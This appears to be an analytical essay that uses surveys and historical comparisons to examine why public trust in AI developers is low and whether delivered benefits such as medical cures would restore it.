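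Nobody can yet read the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's attempt at a version for humans ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true and had written hundreds of papers on what would follow from it, so those consequences are now proved too. But mathematicians had mainly hoped that a proof would contain new ideas they could use elsewhere, and they can't yet tell whether this one does. Human experts have managed to work through an earlier AI proof, of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

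These mathematical results have so far brought no practical benefit to a nurse or a bus driver, and it's hard to say when they might. Pure mathematics can take decades to become useful, and some of it never does. The results make the developers' other promises somewhat more believable, because they came much sooner than informed people expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. But early results in mathematics are only modest evidence that benefits in medicine will also come early, because new ideas there still have to go through trials.

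### What a person would notice

| | Benefit | Available since | What an ordinary person gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People can feel it** | Chatbots | November 2022 | Everyday help, worth little to the typical user until 2025 or 2026 |
| | AI acne prescriptions | October 2026, in Utah | A saved appointment |
| **It reaches people unseen** | AI-supported mammograms | 2021, in the Swedish trial | Earlier diagnosis for about one woman in 700 per screening |
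| | Better hurricane forecasts | June 2025 | Up to a day's more useful warning |
| | Spending on data centres | Mid-2024 | Some jobs, and a small rise in GDP |
| **Still to come** | Rentosertib | Late 2029 or 2030, if it works | A treatment for a deadly lung disease |
| | Uses for the new mathematics | Unknown | Unknown |
| | Lower living costs from higher productivity | Unknown | Cheaper goods and services |

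Smith is right that AI's benefits are already here, so the claim that it has brought ordinary people only harm is wrong. More than half of American adults under 65 use AI, far more than have lost a job to it. The harms described in the previous section have mostly not reached adults directly either. Small benefits have probably reached more people than small harms have.

The claim that AI's risks arrive before its benefits is about the large promised benefits, and it holds up well for those. AI has not yet brought cures or lower living costs. It has brought discoveries, but these came four years after students started handing in essays written by ChatGPT, and so far they have helped mathematicians more than anyone else. In medicine and forecasting, the benefits that are both large and well supported by evidence reach people through institutions, in a form they can't see.

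The claim also fits some years better than others. In the autumn of 2023, students in the Turkish trial were already learning less with an ordinary chatbot, and more than a year later the typical American user still valued AI at only about 50 cents a month. By March 2026, that figure had risen more than twentyfold. If people judge developers by what AI does for them now, distrust should have started to ease among regular users. The 44% who don't use chatbots have had no such improvement. They can see data centres, but they may not know when AI has given them a better mammogram or storm warning.

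## What surveys show about the causes of distrust

Surveys are the main evidence on whether distrust has eased as AI has become more useful. They also allow a rough test of the rival explanations for distrust, which differ on when it should have risen, who should feel it, where, and about which uses of AI.

| | Harms came before benefits | Developers' own warnings | Power and unequal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
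| **When distrust rises** | As harms spread, easing once benefits reach people | After prominent warnings, even without any harm | Partly before ChatGPT, then as a few firms grow richer |
| **Who distrusts most** | People who meet the harms and get few benefits | People who hear most of what executives say | People with low incomes and little influence |
| **Which countries** | Those with more early harm or less visible benefit | Those where the warnings get most coverage | Very unequal ones, and those with no AI giants of their own |
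| **Which uses** | Uses that have already hurt people | Uses linked to catastrophe or mass job loss | Any use that a few firms control |

The predictions overlap, because a 23-year-old who can't find an office job, has heard Amodei's forecast about entry-level work and has no savings fits all of them.

### When concern rose

The longest regular survey series, run by Pew, measures sentiment towards AI, not trust in its developers. Pew asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), published in August, gives the latest figures, and *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (Pew Research Center, 2026) lists the dates of each survey.

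| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 survey began 12 days after ChatGPT came out, when most people had barely heard of it. Concern then rose by 14 points in under eight months and has changed little since. The latest survey covered 3,488 people and has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small changes after 2023 could be due to chance.

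The same thing happened in other countries. The polling company Ipsos (2026), which has run a similar survey for five years, found that nervousness about AI had risen in every country surveyed, but that almost all of the increase came in the first year, around ChatGPT's release. In every survey since 2023, 63% or 64% of people in the United States have said that AI products make them nervous.

This timing fits poorly with the ordering claim. By August 2023 students were using ChatGPT for homework, but the first payroll study and the Raine lawsuit came two years later. Most people who became concerned that year can't have been reacting to lost jobs or deaths linked to chatbots. They could have been reacting to harms they expected. McClain and Park note that job loss was already among the main reasons for concern in 2021.

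The warnings fit the timing better. Hinton left Google and hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, two or three months before Pew's survey. But people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time in those months and could draw their own conclusions about office jobs. The warnings continued through 2025 and 2026, yet overall concern stayed within two points of its 2023 level.

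Power and unequal gains are the weakest explanation for the jump in distrust between December and August, because the ownership of technology companies didn't change much in that time. They may still explain some of the earlier distrust.

The Pew series asked about concern, not trust, but journalists often treat it as a measure of trust. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, wrote that the rise from 37% to 52% means "the more people see of AI, the less they trust it". However, people have seen far more of AI since 2023 without becoming more concerned on average.

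### The young and the middle-aged moved in opposite directions

The flat average since 2023 hides two large changes that nearly cancel out. These are the shares of each age group who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% | +13 |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% | +3 |
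| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% | −12 |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% | −2 |

Concern among young adults rose mostly after August 2024, while the shortfall in entry-level jobs was growing. Older Americans heard the same warnings and lived with the same concentration of power, but their concern rose much less over those two years, and among people aged 50 to 64 it fell. Payroll records show little harm to experienced workers so far. The age pattern is therefore some of the best survey evidence that early harms raise concern, at least among the people they affect.

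Many young adults must have changed their minds between 2023 and 2026, because new people entering the age group can't explain the rise in concern. About a quarter of the people aged 18 to 29 in 2026 were too young for the 2023 survey. About 94% of them would have to be mainly concerned to bring the average up to 55% if everyone else had stayed at 42%.

Worry about jobs is probably part of the reason. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But concern about AI doesn't always rise with the expectation of job losses. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, while the share mainly concerned about AI fell nine points.

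A harm can worry many more people than it affects. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports on an Axios and Generation Lab survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34. Only 3% said their employer had replaced them with AI, but another 24% said they knew somebody this had happened to. These figures are compatible, because if 3% of young people have lost a job this way and each respondent would hear about it from ten friends, the chance that at least one of those friends has is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Talev notes that the real number of such losses is probably smaller, and some of those friends may have blamed AI for an ordinary layoff. Even so, about a quarter of young Americans believe they know someone who lost a job to AI.

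Young people's complaints about AI go well beyond work. According to Brookings' *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z's trust in AI*, 61% of them expect AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and 58% expect it to damage people's ability to form meaningful relationships, both about 20 points higher than among people over 65. A Gallup survey described in *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds* (Pan, 2026) found that more than half of Americans aged 14 to 29 used generative AI at least weekly, even as their distrust and resentment grew.

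Distrust of AI may also partly reflect a generally bad mood. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, told Talev that young people are "thumbs-down on everything", including the president, the economy and both parties, and that AI is an easy thing to point to. Fortune (2025) reported similar findings from the Harvard Youth Poll, in which young Americans had little confidence in government, parties or the media. General gloom could explain why the young are less trusting than their parents. It explains less convincingly why their concern about AI rose by 16 points in two years, unless the gloom deepened just as fast.

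### Whether people trust the companies

Several surveys ask about developers, and they give very different impressions. In the most dramatic, published in August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) lists the shares who answered "don't trust": 81% for Alex Karp of the software company Palantir, 79% for the investor Peter Thiel, 71% for Mark Zuckerberg, 70% for Elon Musk and 69% for Sam Altman. *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026) reports 75% for Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35% trusting him.

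The CNBC results would make sense if people tended to choose "don't trust" for names they didn't recognise. Most young Americans probably don't know who Amodei is. In *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), which draws on the polling company Morning Consult's daily surveys, 73% of American adults had no opinion of Anthropic. It would be odd if young Americans really thought worse of Amodei than of Musk, who is far more famous and at least as controversial. Nadella doesn't fit this explanation very well, since he is hardly a celebrity, but people at least know Microsoft.

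Declining to trust a stranger is reasonable, and it counts as low trust under Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition. But it isn't a loss of trust, and it doesn't take early harms or alarming interviews to explain it.

Morning Consult avoids part of this problem by letting people say they don't know. It asks whether they trust each brand "to do the right thing". In March and April 2026, 32% of American adults trusted OpenAI at least somewhat, 23% trusted it little or not at all, and 44% had no opinion. For Anthropic, 17% trusted it and 9% didn't. So among people with an opinion, more trusted each company than distrusted it.

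| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do you trust companies to develop AI safely? | US adults, February 2026 | 59% don't |
| Can AI companies be trusted to use AI responsibly? | 1,048 US adults, May 2026 | "Cannot" ahead by 14 points |
| Do you trust OpenAI to do the right thing? | US adults, March–April 2026 | "Trust" ahead by 9 points |
| Who do you trust to act responsibly on AI? | 1,000+ Americans aged 18–34, August 2026 | 69% don't trust Altman |

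The first result comes from a Pew survey described in *Only 16 percent of Americans think AI will have a positive impact* (2026), and Laughlin reported the next two. People sound much more trusting when asked about a brand in general than when asked about safety or responsibility. Perhaps they think OpenAI makes a good product but don't want to rely on its judgment about anything dangerous. That is close to the distinction between ability and benevolence, though none of these questions tests it directly.

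The May survey also asked whom people trust to use AI responsibly. AI companies scored −14, better than news organisations (−22) and the federal government (−28). Respondents gave positive scores only to themselves, their families and their friends. This supports Amodei's view that distrust of AI developers is part of a much older distrust of institutions.

### How trust in developers has changed

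Laughlin's figures include the best available data on how trust in AI developers has changed. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands (the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) was 6.2 points in January 2025. It rose to 12.1 in October and fell to 8.5 by April 2026, still slightly above its starting level. Pew found no real change in concern about AI over roughly the same period, which is another reason to treat concern about AI and trust in its developers as separate measures.

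Trust rose while more people started using chatbots, so small benefits from using them may have helped build trust for a while. The share of Americans who said they use one rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. But trust stopped rising after October, even though use kept growing.

Laughlin links the reversal to bad news in late 2025, when technology companies blamed layoffs on AI, leading chatbots were involved in mental-health and privacy incidents, and deepfakes spread. These are early harms, so the timing supports the claim that people lose trust when AI's harms arrive before its benefits. But the reversal happened mainly among Democrats, even though layoffs and deepfakes harm members of both parties. Democrats' net trust fell from more than 12 in October to 7.4 in April, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Democrats may have paid more attention to such stories, or they may have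 turned against companies that had grown close to the Trump administration. In the second case, the companies' ties to political power would explain the drop better than the timing of AI's harms.

Ratings of AI brands also moved in different directions. In the year to April 2026, Google's Gemini gained 6 points and Anthropic gained 1.4, while OpenAI lost 2.2, Meta AI lost 5 and Elon Musk's xAI lost 5.5. All five were selling much the same technology, and none had delivered a benefit as large as a cure for cancer, so the order in which AI's harms and benefits arrive can't explain the differences. There is also no sign in these figures that Amodei's warnings badly damaged Anthropic, but so few people have an opinion of the company that a change of 1.4 points means little.

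### Rich and poor, users and non-users

Income separates people who trust developers from people who don't about as sharply as age does. These are Laughlin's net trust scores for American adults in March and April 2026:

| Lower trust | Score | Higher trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income under $50,000 | 7.8 | Household income of $100,000 or more | 23.7 |
| Gen Z | 4.1 | Millennials | 17.7 |
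| No college degree | 8.3 | College degree | 17.9 |
| Rural | 6.8 | Urban | 17.9 |
| Women | 8.7 | Men | 15.6 |

On using AI responsibly, higher-income adults gave AI companies a score of +11 and lower-income adults gave them −22. We would expect this if people trust developers when they themselves share in the gains. Richer Americans are more likely to own shares and to have jobs in which a chatbot saves an hour a day.

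The ordering claim can also explain the income gap. If AI's benefits reached well-paid office workers first, everyone else is still waiting for them. The gap in a single survey can't show whether poorer people object to the wait or to the unfairness, and most of them may not separate the two.

People who use AI a lot also tend to like it more. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported that heavy internet users across 25 countries were more enthusiastic about AI, and that women, older people and those with less education were more concerned. Someone might conclude that using AI wins people over. Suppose, however, that there are 100 people, that 50 of them trusted AI companies from the start, and that nobody ever changes their mind. Forty of the trusting people take up chatbots, and so do ten of the distrustful ones:

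| | Trust AI companies | Don't trust them | Share who trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Don't use them | 10 | 40 | 20% |

A survey could find that users are four times as likely to trust AI companies even if using a chatbot affected nobody's trust. To learn whether use changes trust, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they start using AI, or assign some of them to use it at random. Surveys that question each person once can rule out a few explanations, but they can't identify the cause of this gap or of the gaps by income, age and country.

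People who use AI more don't always trust it more. In a survey of young Africans described by Stuff, more frequent users seemed more worried about AI, and daily users were especially concerned about who owns their data. Young Americans combine heavy use with low trust, as do the under-35s in Ipsos' survey of 32 countries, who were both the most excited age group (56%) and the most nervous (52%).

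Experience with AI could make people more comfortable with it but less hopeful about its effect on society. In Talev's poll, 71% of young adults were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year before. But in a Pew survey from February 2026, 14% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a positive effect on society, according to Brookings. A student can be comfortable asking ChatGPT for a summary and still expect AI to badly damage the job market.

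The same split exists in Britain. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults, in which 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% must have felt both. Between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted what chatbots told them about subjects such as health, law and elections, but this measures trust in the tool rather than in the company behind it. The sample was also unusually familiar with technology, since 93% had used a chatbot.

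### What the experts think

In 2024, Pew put similar questions to more than 5,000 ordinary Americans and more than 1,000 people who had published research on AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) summarises the results: the experts were far more optimistic, particularly about medical care, the economy and education. AI researchers know the warnings about AI better than almost anyone, and some of them wrote those warnings, so their optimism suggests that hearing about the risks is not enough to turn people against AI.

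Experts' optimism counts against a simple version of the warnings explanation, but experts differ from the public in more than knowledge. They chose to work on AI, many earn a lot from it, and they see what it can do long before anyone else. Their optimism fits the other two explanations at least as well.

Loakman and Lin ran a smaller survey of 76 people who work on AI and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. They asked whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available copyrighted work without permission. Among the public, 90% said no and 4% said yes. Among the practitioners, 64% said no and 31% said yes. They recruited through university mailing lists, social media and Reddit, so the exact numbers don't represent any country. A gap this wide is still informative, because the question is whether companies may take other people's work, and the answer doesn't depend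 on how long benefits such as cures take to arrive.

### The same technology in different countries

People in Lima and Chicago can use much the same chatbots, and both are still waiting for big benefits such as a cure for cancer. If that wait were enough to cause distrust, we would expect roughly similar attitudes in both cities. Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in March and April 2026, asking separately whether products and services that use AI made them excited and whether they made them nervous.

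| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America (US and Canada) | 29% | 65% |

The regions differ much more in excitement than in nervousness. People in Asia and the Pacific were slightly more nervous than Europeans but far more excited. Indians and Americans were almost equally nervous, at 63% and 64%. But 79% of Indians were excited, compared with 33% of Americans, which suggests that many Americans lack hope about AI more than they lack reassurance.

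One possible reason is that people in countries with more excitement about AI think it has already helped them. In South Korea, 75% said AI products had profoundly changed their daily life in the past three to five years, as did 85% in China and 36% in the United States. A change isn't necessarily an improvement, but this fits the idea that people warm to AI when they can see its effects. Ipsos also found more excitement in countries where more people expect AI to improve their economy, though enthusiasts would naturally give hopeful answers to both questions.

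Rich countries may also have more to lose early on, because more of their people do office work that chatbots can help with or replace. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported on a Pew survey of 37 countries in which concern was especially widespread in high-income ones. A chatbot that gives mediocre medical advice could be a real gain in a village without a doctor but might add little in Toronto.

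Wealth predicts distrust better than language does. Laughlin compared net trust in ChatGPT across 28 countries and found that the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia averaged 9.7 points, about 30 points below the average for the rest. This seems to support the explanation that executives' warnings cause distrust, since most of the warnings were in English. But much of the news in Nigeria is also in English, and Nigeria had the highest score, 80.4. South Africa scored 50.2.

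The power explanation fits these results less well. OpenAI's owners are mostly American, and a Nigerian has even less influence over the company than someone in Ohio. People in Brazil, Colombia and South Africa trust ChatGPT far more than Americans do, although these countries are among the world's most unequal and Juma would have expected fierce arguments about technology there. Ipsos suggests that people who want to change their position in the world see AI as a short cut, while people in comfortable countries want to protect what they have. If so, inequality could make AI more attractive to those who hope to catch up.

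National comparisons need caution. People in some countries agree more readily with almost any survey statement, which may be part of why Indians report being both very excited and very nervous. Online surveys in poorer countries also tend to reach richer, better-connected people. Wording matters a great deal too. Brazil is one of the more enthusiastic countries in Laughlin's comparison, but when Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries to weigh concern against excitement in 2025, about half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, which put Brazil among the more worried countries.

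Excitement about AI doesn't guarantee trust in the companies that use it. In Ipsos' survey, 74% of South Koreans were excited about AI products, but only 36% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. In Italy, 47% were excited about AI products and 61% trusted the companies to protect their data.

Attitudes can also change quickly without any obvious change in who holds power. The share of Germans who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In Ipsos' next survey, a year later, that share had fallen from 47% to 37%, and the British share from 46% to 38%.

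### Which uses people welcome

In Laughlin's May survey, more Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on healthcare over the next five years than a negative one, by 14 points. Daily life (+7) and education (+5) were the only other areas with a positive balance. The balance was negative for job opportunities (−8), energy prices (−13), children and young people (−14), and privacy (−24).

This makes Jasmine Sun's account look incomplete. If people distrusted developers mainly because they had given up on the promised benefits, healthcare should be one of the areas they are most cynical about. Instead, 30% of Americans agreed that AI companies are helping to advance medical and scientific research, nearly the highest score for any favourable statement. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. Some people evidently believe that AI companies are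 helping medicine but don't trust their leaders. However, 30% is still a low level of agreement, and expecting better healthcare isn't the same as expecting a cure for cancer.

The same survey offered 16 critical statements about AI companies. Sorting some of them by explanation gives a rough idea of what bothers people:

| Complaint about AI companies | Share who agree | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
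| People have used their products to spread misinformation | 39% | Early harms |
| Their products threaten people's jobs | 38% | Early harms or warnings |
| They dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risks | 33% | Too little warning |
| They put profit above the public good | 31% | Power and unequal gains |
| People form unhealthy relationships with their products | 31% | Early harms |
| They have too much influence | 30% | Power and unequal gains |
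| They force their products on consumers | 23% | Power and unequal gains |
| Their products could really end human civilisation | 20% | Warnings |

More Americans think that developers play down the risks of AI than think it could end civilisation. This finding is close to the opposite of Gavin Baker's complaint, and it suggests that cheerful messaging could backfire. It doesn't refute the complaint, since warnings might frighten people who then resent any sign of complacency. Fear of losing control of AI may also be more common than the 20% figure suggests. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* described a June 2026 poll in several countries in which many respondents, unprompted, imagined AI taking control.

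Respondents agreed about as much with complaints about harm as with complaints about power, and the survey had no question about which mattered most. The list of complaints also included nothing like "they haven't delivered what they promised", so the survey can't show whether late benefits contribute to distrust.

In Morning Consult's ranking of 198 product categories, AI has the tenth-highest level of distrust among people who know the brands. Prescription medicines have the eighth-highest, so contributions to medicine may not repair the AI industry's reputation.

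### How deep the feeling goes

The blogger Matthew Yglesias is sceptical of the talk of a massive political revolt against AI. In *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real* (February 2026), he wrote that such talk had become conventional wisdom even among AI executives, several of whom had told him privately that they expected it to be a major issue in the 2028 election. He thinks people who oppose data centres are worried about local effects, not about AI.

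Surveys give some reason to doubt that distrust of AI companies will decide many votes. Concern about AI has been flat since 2023. On average, 58% of Americans have no opinion of a given leading AI brand, and Laughlin warns that the opinions people do have aren't yet firm. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, argued in October that most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's best interests. But people who distrust those leaders can still vote entirely on other issues, such as the price of food. In Talev's poll, 96% of young adults were concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, petrol or utilities, and 40% were extremely concerned.

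Events since February have somewhat weakened Yglesias's case. Young adults became more concerned than ever, and in November voters backed limits on data centres nearly everywhere they were on the ballot. He could fairly answer that those votes were about local effects, as he had said. Local effects may also explain why 60% of young adults in the CNBC survey wanted data centre construction to slow down.

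The claim that AI's risks arrive before its benefits hardly depends on whether people who object to higher electricity bills are objecting to "AI". Those bills are one of the early harms, and they affect voters on the issue they care about most. If data centres keep raising the cost of power, AI could influence elections even if few people ever name it as their main concern.

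## Whether delivered benefits would restore trust

Amodei's remedy for distrust follows from the claim that AI's risks may arrive before its benefits. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote in the August post that The Next Web quoted, and he doesn't think advertising will win people over. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November he had told investors in Anthropic's stock market listing that AI could cure cancer within a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and other doctors called that timeline impossible.

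If the doctors are right, people who distrust Amodei will be able to cite a missed deadline by 2036. Even if he is right, the benefits may not restore trust. Nobody can test this on AI yet, but earlier technologies give some idea of what to expect.

### Food that shoppers didn't need

The first genetically modified (GM) crops offered farmers higher yields and lower pesticide costs, while shoppers got food that looked and tasted much as before. *Change's Challengers*, a review of Juma's book in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him as writing that an innovation that mostly benefits producers exposes them to collective action by consumers.

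Many experts assumed that Europeans opposed GM food because they exaggerated its risks. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) tested a different explanation with a 1999 survey of 17 European countries. The study sorted 4,524 people by whether they expected GM food to benefit many people and whether they thought it posed risks to future generations, leaving out anyone who was neutral or unsure.

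| What people saw in GM food | Share of people | Share of them who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits but no risks | 14% | 81% |
| Benefits and risks | 18% | 52% |
| Neither | 6% | 27% |
| Risks but no benefits | 62% | 17% |

Support was 35 points higher among people who saw both risks and benefits than among people who saw only risks. It was only 10 points higher among people who saw neither. So reassuring people about safety would probably have achieved little by itself.

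We can use the table to estimate how much a visible benefit might have helped. Overall, about 33% of these people supported GM food. Suppose everyone in the largest group came to see a benefit, kept worrying about the risks, and supported GM food as often as the people who already saw both. Total support would rise to 55%. If the same people stopped worrying but still saw no benefit, it would rise only to 39%.

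This supports Amodei, as does another example from Gaskell and colleagues. Europeans often heard that mobile phones might damage the brain, especially in children, but they bought more phones every year because phones were useful. Americans were also more likely than Europeans to call GM food useful (69% to 46%), which may be one reason they objected to it less.

However, the estimate assumes that seeing a benefit makes people more supportive, and a single survey can't show that. Distrust may instead have stopped some people from seeing benefits. Respondents said whether government, industry and shops were each doing a good or a bad job on biotechnology. For each "bad job" fewer that they gave, their odds of seeing only risks, rather than both risks and benefits, were about 22% lower. If AI works the same way, developers will need some trust before the benefits they deliver can earn them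 more.

Later evidence on GM food is mixed. In another official survey, Europeans said they would refuse it even if it offered benefits such as a lower price, better taste or less pesticide residue, according to Scoop's *European Consumers Not Tempted to GM Food*. These questions were hypothetical, and people don't always shop the way they answer surveys. Zeneca's GM tomato purée outsold other brands before supply problems ended its sale, according to a press release on Scoop that defends GM food. But people may have bought the purée for its price without trusting Zeneca.

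GM food is a good comparison for people who don't use chatbots and can't see how a nearby data centre benefits them, but a worse one for regular users, who already get something from AI. The figures in the table also measure support for a technology, not trust in the companies behind it. In focus groups across ten countries, Gaskell and colleagues found that people were generally positive about medical biotechnology but asked why anyone would change food that was already good, a question they wouldn't ask about a cancer cure.

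### A vaccine within a year

Covid-19 vaccines come much closer to the test Amodei has in mind. An industry with a poor reputation quickly produced something of enormous value, and people knew which companies had made it.

Gallup asks Americans every August how they view the pharmaceutical industry. In the table below, the 2019 figures come from Gallup (2019) and those for the next three years from BenefitsPRO (2023). The last three rows come from Gallup's *Retail, Pharmaceutical Industries Slip in Public Esteem*, Gallup (2024) and Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*.

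| August | Positive view | Negative view | Vaccines at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27% | 58% | No pandemic yet |
| 2020 | 34% | | In trials |
| 2021 | 31% | | Free to all American adults |
| 2022 | 25% | | Widely used |
| 2023 | 18% | 60% | Widely used |
| 2024 | | 61% | Widely used |
| 2025 | 8 points higher than in 2024 | About 60% | Widely used |

The industry's rating rose while companies were still working on the vaccines and fell after they delivered them. The August 2020 poll came about four months before American regulators authorised the first vaccine. By 2023 the rating was nine points lower than before the pandemic.

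The public was probably grateful to drug companies for a short time in between. In March 2021, with vaccination under way, the progressive think tank Data for Progress found that 56% of likely voters had a favourable opinion of pharmaceutical companies, 65% of Pfizer and 60% of Moderna. Gallup's figures aren't directly comparable because its question has a neutral option, but its August poll suggests that any such gratitude had faded within months.

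Most of the later fall came from Republicans. Their positive rating of the industry averaged 37% from 2001 to 2019 and reached 45% in 2020, when drug companies were working with the Trump administration. It then dropped to 26% in 2022 and 13% in 2023. Democrats' rating in 2023 was only slightly below their earlier average of 31%. The vaccines worked equally well for members of both parties, so the benefit itself can't explain the difference. Gallup notes that some leading Republicans and conservatives had criticised the industry, and Covid vaccines in particular.

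The damage also went beyond drug companies. The share of Americans who said science had a mostly positive effect on society fell from 73% in January 2019 to 57%, according to the Pew Research Center, even though scientists had produced one of the fastest medical successes in history in the meantime.

The vaccines may still have helped the industry's rating, which might have fallen further without them. They did nothing about older complaints such as the price of medicines. Their benefit is also hard to notice. A vaccinated person who doesn't become seriously ill can't tell whether the vaccine was the reason, while someone who feels terrible the next day knows what to blame. A cancer cure might earn more lasting gratitude, because patients who recover can see the difference. But fewer people would feel that gratitude, since only patients with that cancer would get the drug, whereas nearly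 every adult could get a Covid vaccine.

The Covid vaccines cast serious doubt on the idea that one large benefit would be enough to restore trust. They arrived quickly, reached most people and carried their makers' names, but within three years the pharmaceutical industry was less popular than before. An AI company that cured a cancer in 2034 could face the same result by 2037, particularly if one political party had come to see it as an enemy.

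### Wages that took decades to rise

During the Industrial Revolution, workers waited much of a working life for the benefits. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this delay after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage (what pay could buy) rose by only 12%. If wages had kept up with output, the average worker in 1840 would have earned about 30% more.

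| Period | Growth in output per worker, per year | Growth in real wages, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 45 before average wages began to grow. But between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123%, faster than output per worker, which rose by 90%.

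Allen explains the delay with a model of the economy. New machines made capital more valuable, so profits grew from about 20% of national income in the late 18th century to over 40% by the middle of the 19th. Owners invested part of those profits, and around the middle of the 19th century there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology. Wages then began to rise with output. On this account, workers waited because owners collected the early gains, and they eventually benefited because owners had invested some of the money. The claim that harms came before benefits and the complaint that the gains were unequal therefore describe the same events.

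Not all historians accept these figures. Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly, which would make workers the main beneficiaries. Allen finds Clark's data unconvincing. Others blame the delay on wars, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846, so technology may not be the only cause.

Some workers rioted while they waited for the benefits. Farm labourers used to earn up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose by hand. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer of them. In the Captain Swing riots, which began in August 1830, labourers and craftsmen burned barns, looted and broke machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

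Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used old newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with the machines and 13.6% of those without. That difference alone doesn't prove that machines caused riots. For instance, farmers may have avoided buying machines in restless areas, which would hide part of the effect.

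To get around this, Caprettini and Voth used soil type, which affected how much wheat a parish grew. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit. Parishes with more heavy clay had fewer machines and fewer riots. Soil presumably didn't affect rioting directly, so this is fairly good evidence that the machines were a cause. The poor harvest also contributed, and the machines led to more unrest where landowners had already enclosed the common land that poor families relied on. Nearly three-quarters of the parishes with machines had no riot.

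Fewer riots occurred near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. In a post for LSE, Caprettini and Voth suggest that modern societies should consider welfare and alternative jobs instead of slowing new technology.

The threshers were in a similar position to a graduate who can't find a first job because companies expect AI to do the work. The farmer's gain and the labourer's loss were immediate, while the general rise in wages came mostly to the labourer's children. But AI hasn't yet reduced incomes on that scale, and today's graduates can vote, which farm labourers in 1830 could not.

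We also can't tell whether higher wages restored trust, because nobody surveyed the labourers. The army put down the Swing riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, so the quiet that followed is poor evidence that people had forgiven the machines' owners.

### Who gets the credit

A benefit can win trust for a company only if people connect the two. AI developers may get little credit for AI's benefits and be blamed for harms it didn't cause. A woman whose cancer was caught early by AI will probably thank her radiologist. Residents who have an extra day to prepare for a hurricane because of an AI forecast will thank the weather service. A worker whose boss says that AI made the job unnecessary will probably blame AI, even if the real reason was poor sales.

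Suppose that in one year AI saves 100 people in a city from serious illness and puts 20 others out of work. If 10% of the patients credit an AI company and 80% of the workers blame one, the company gains 10 admirers and 16 critics, even though AI helped five times as many people as it hurt. For admirers to equal critics, 16% of the patients would have to credit the company.

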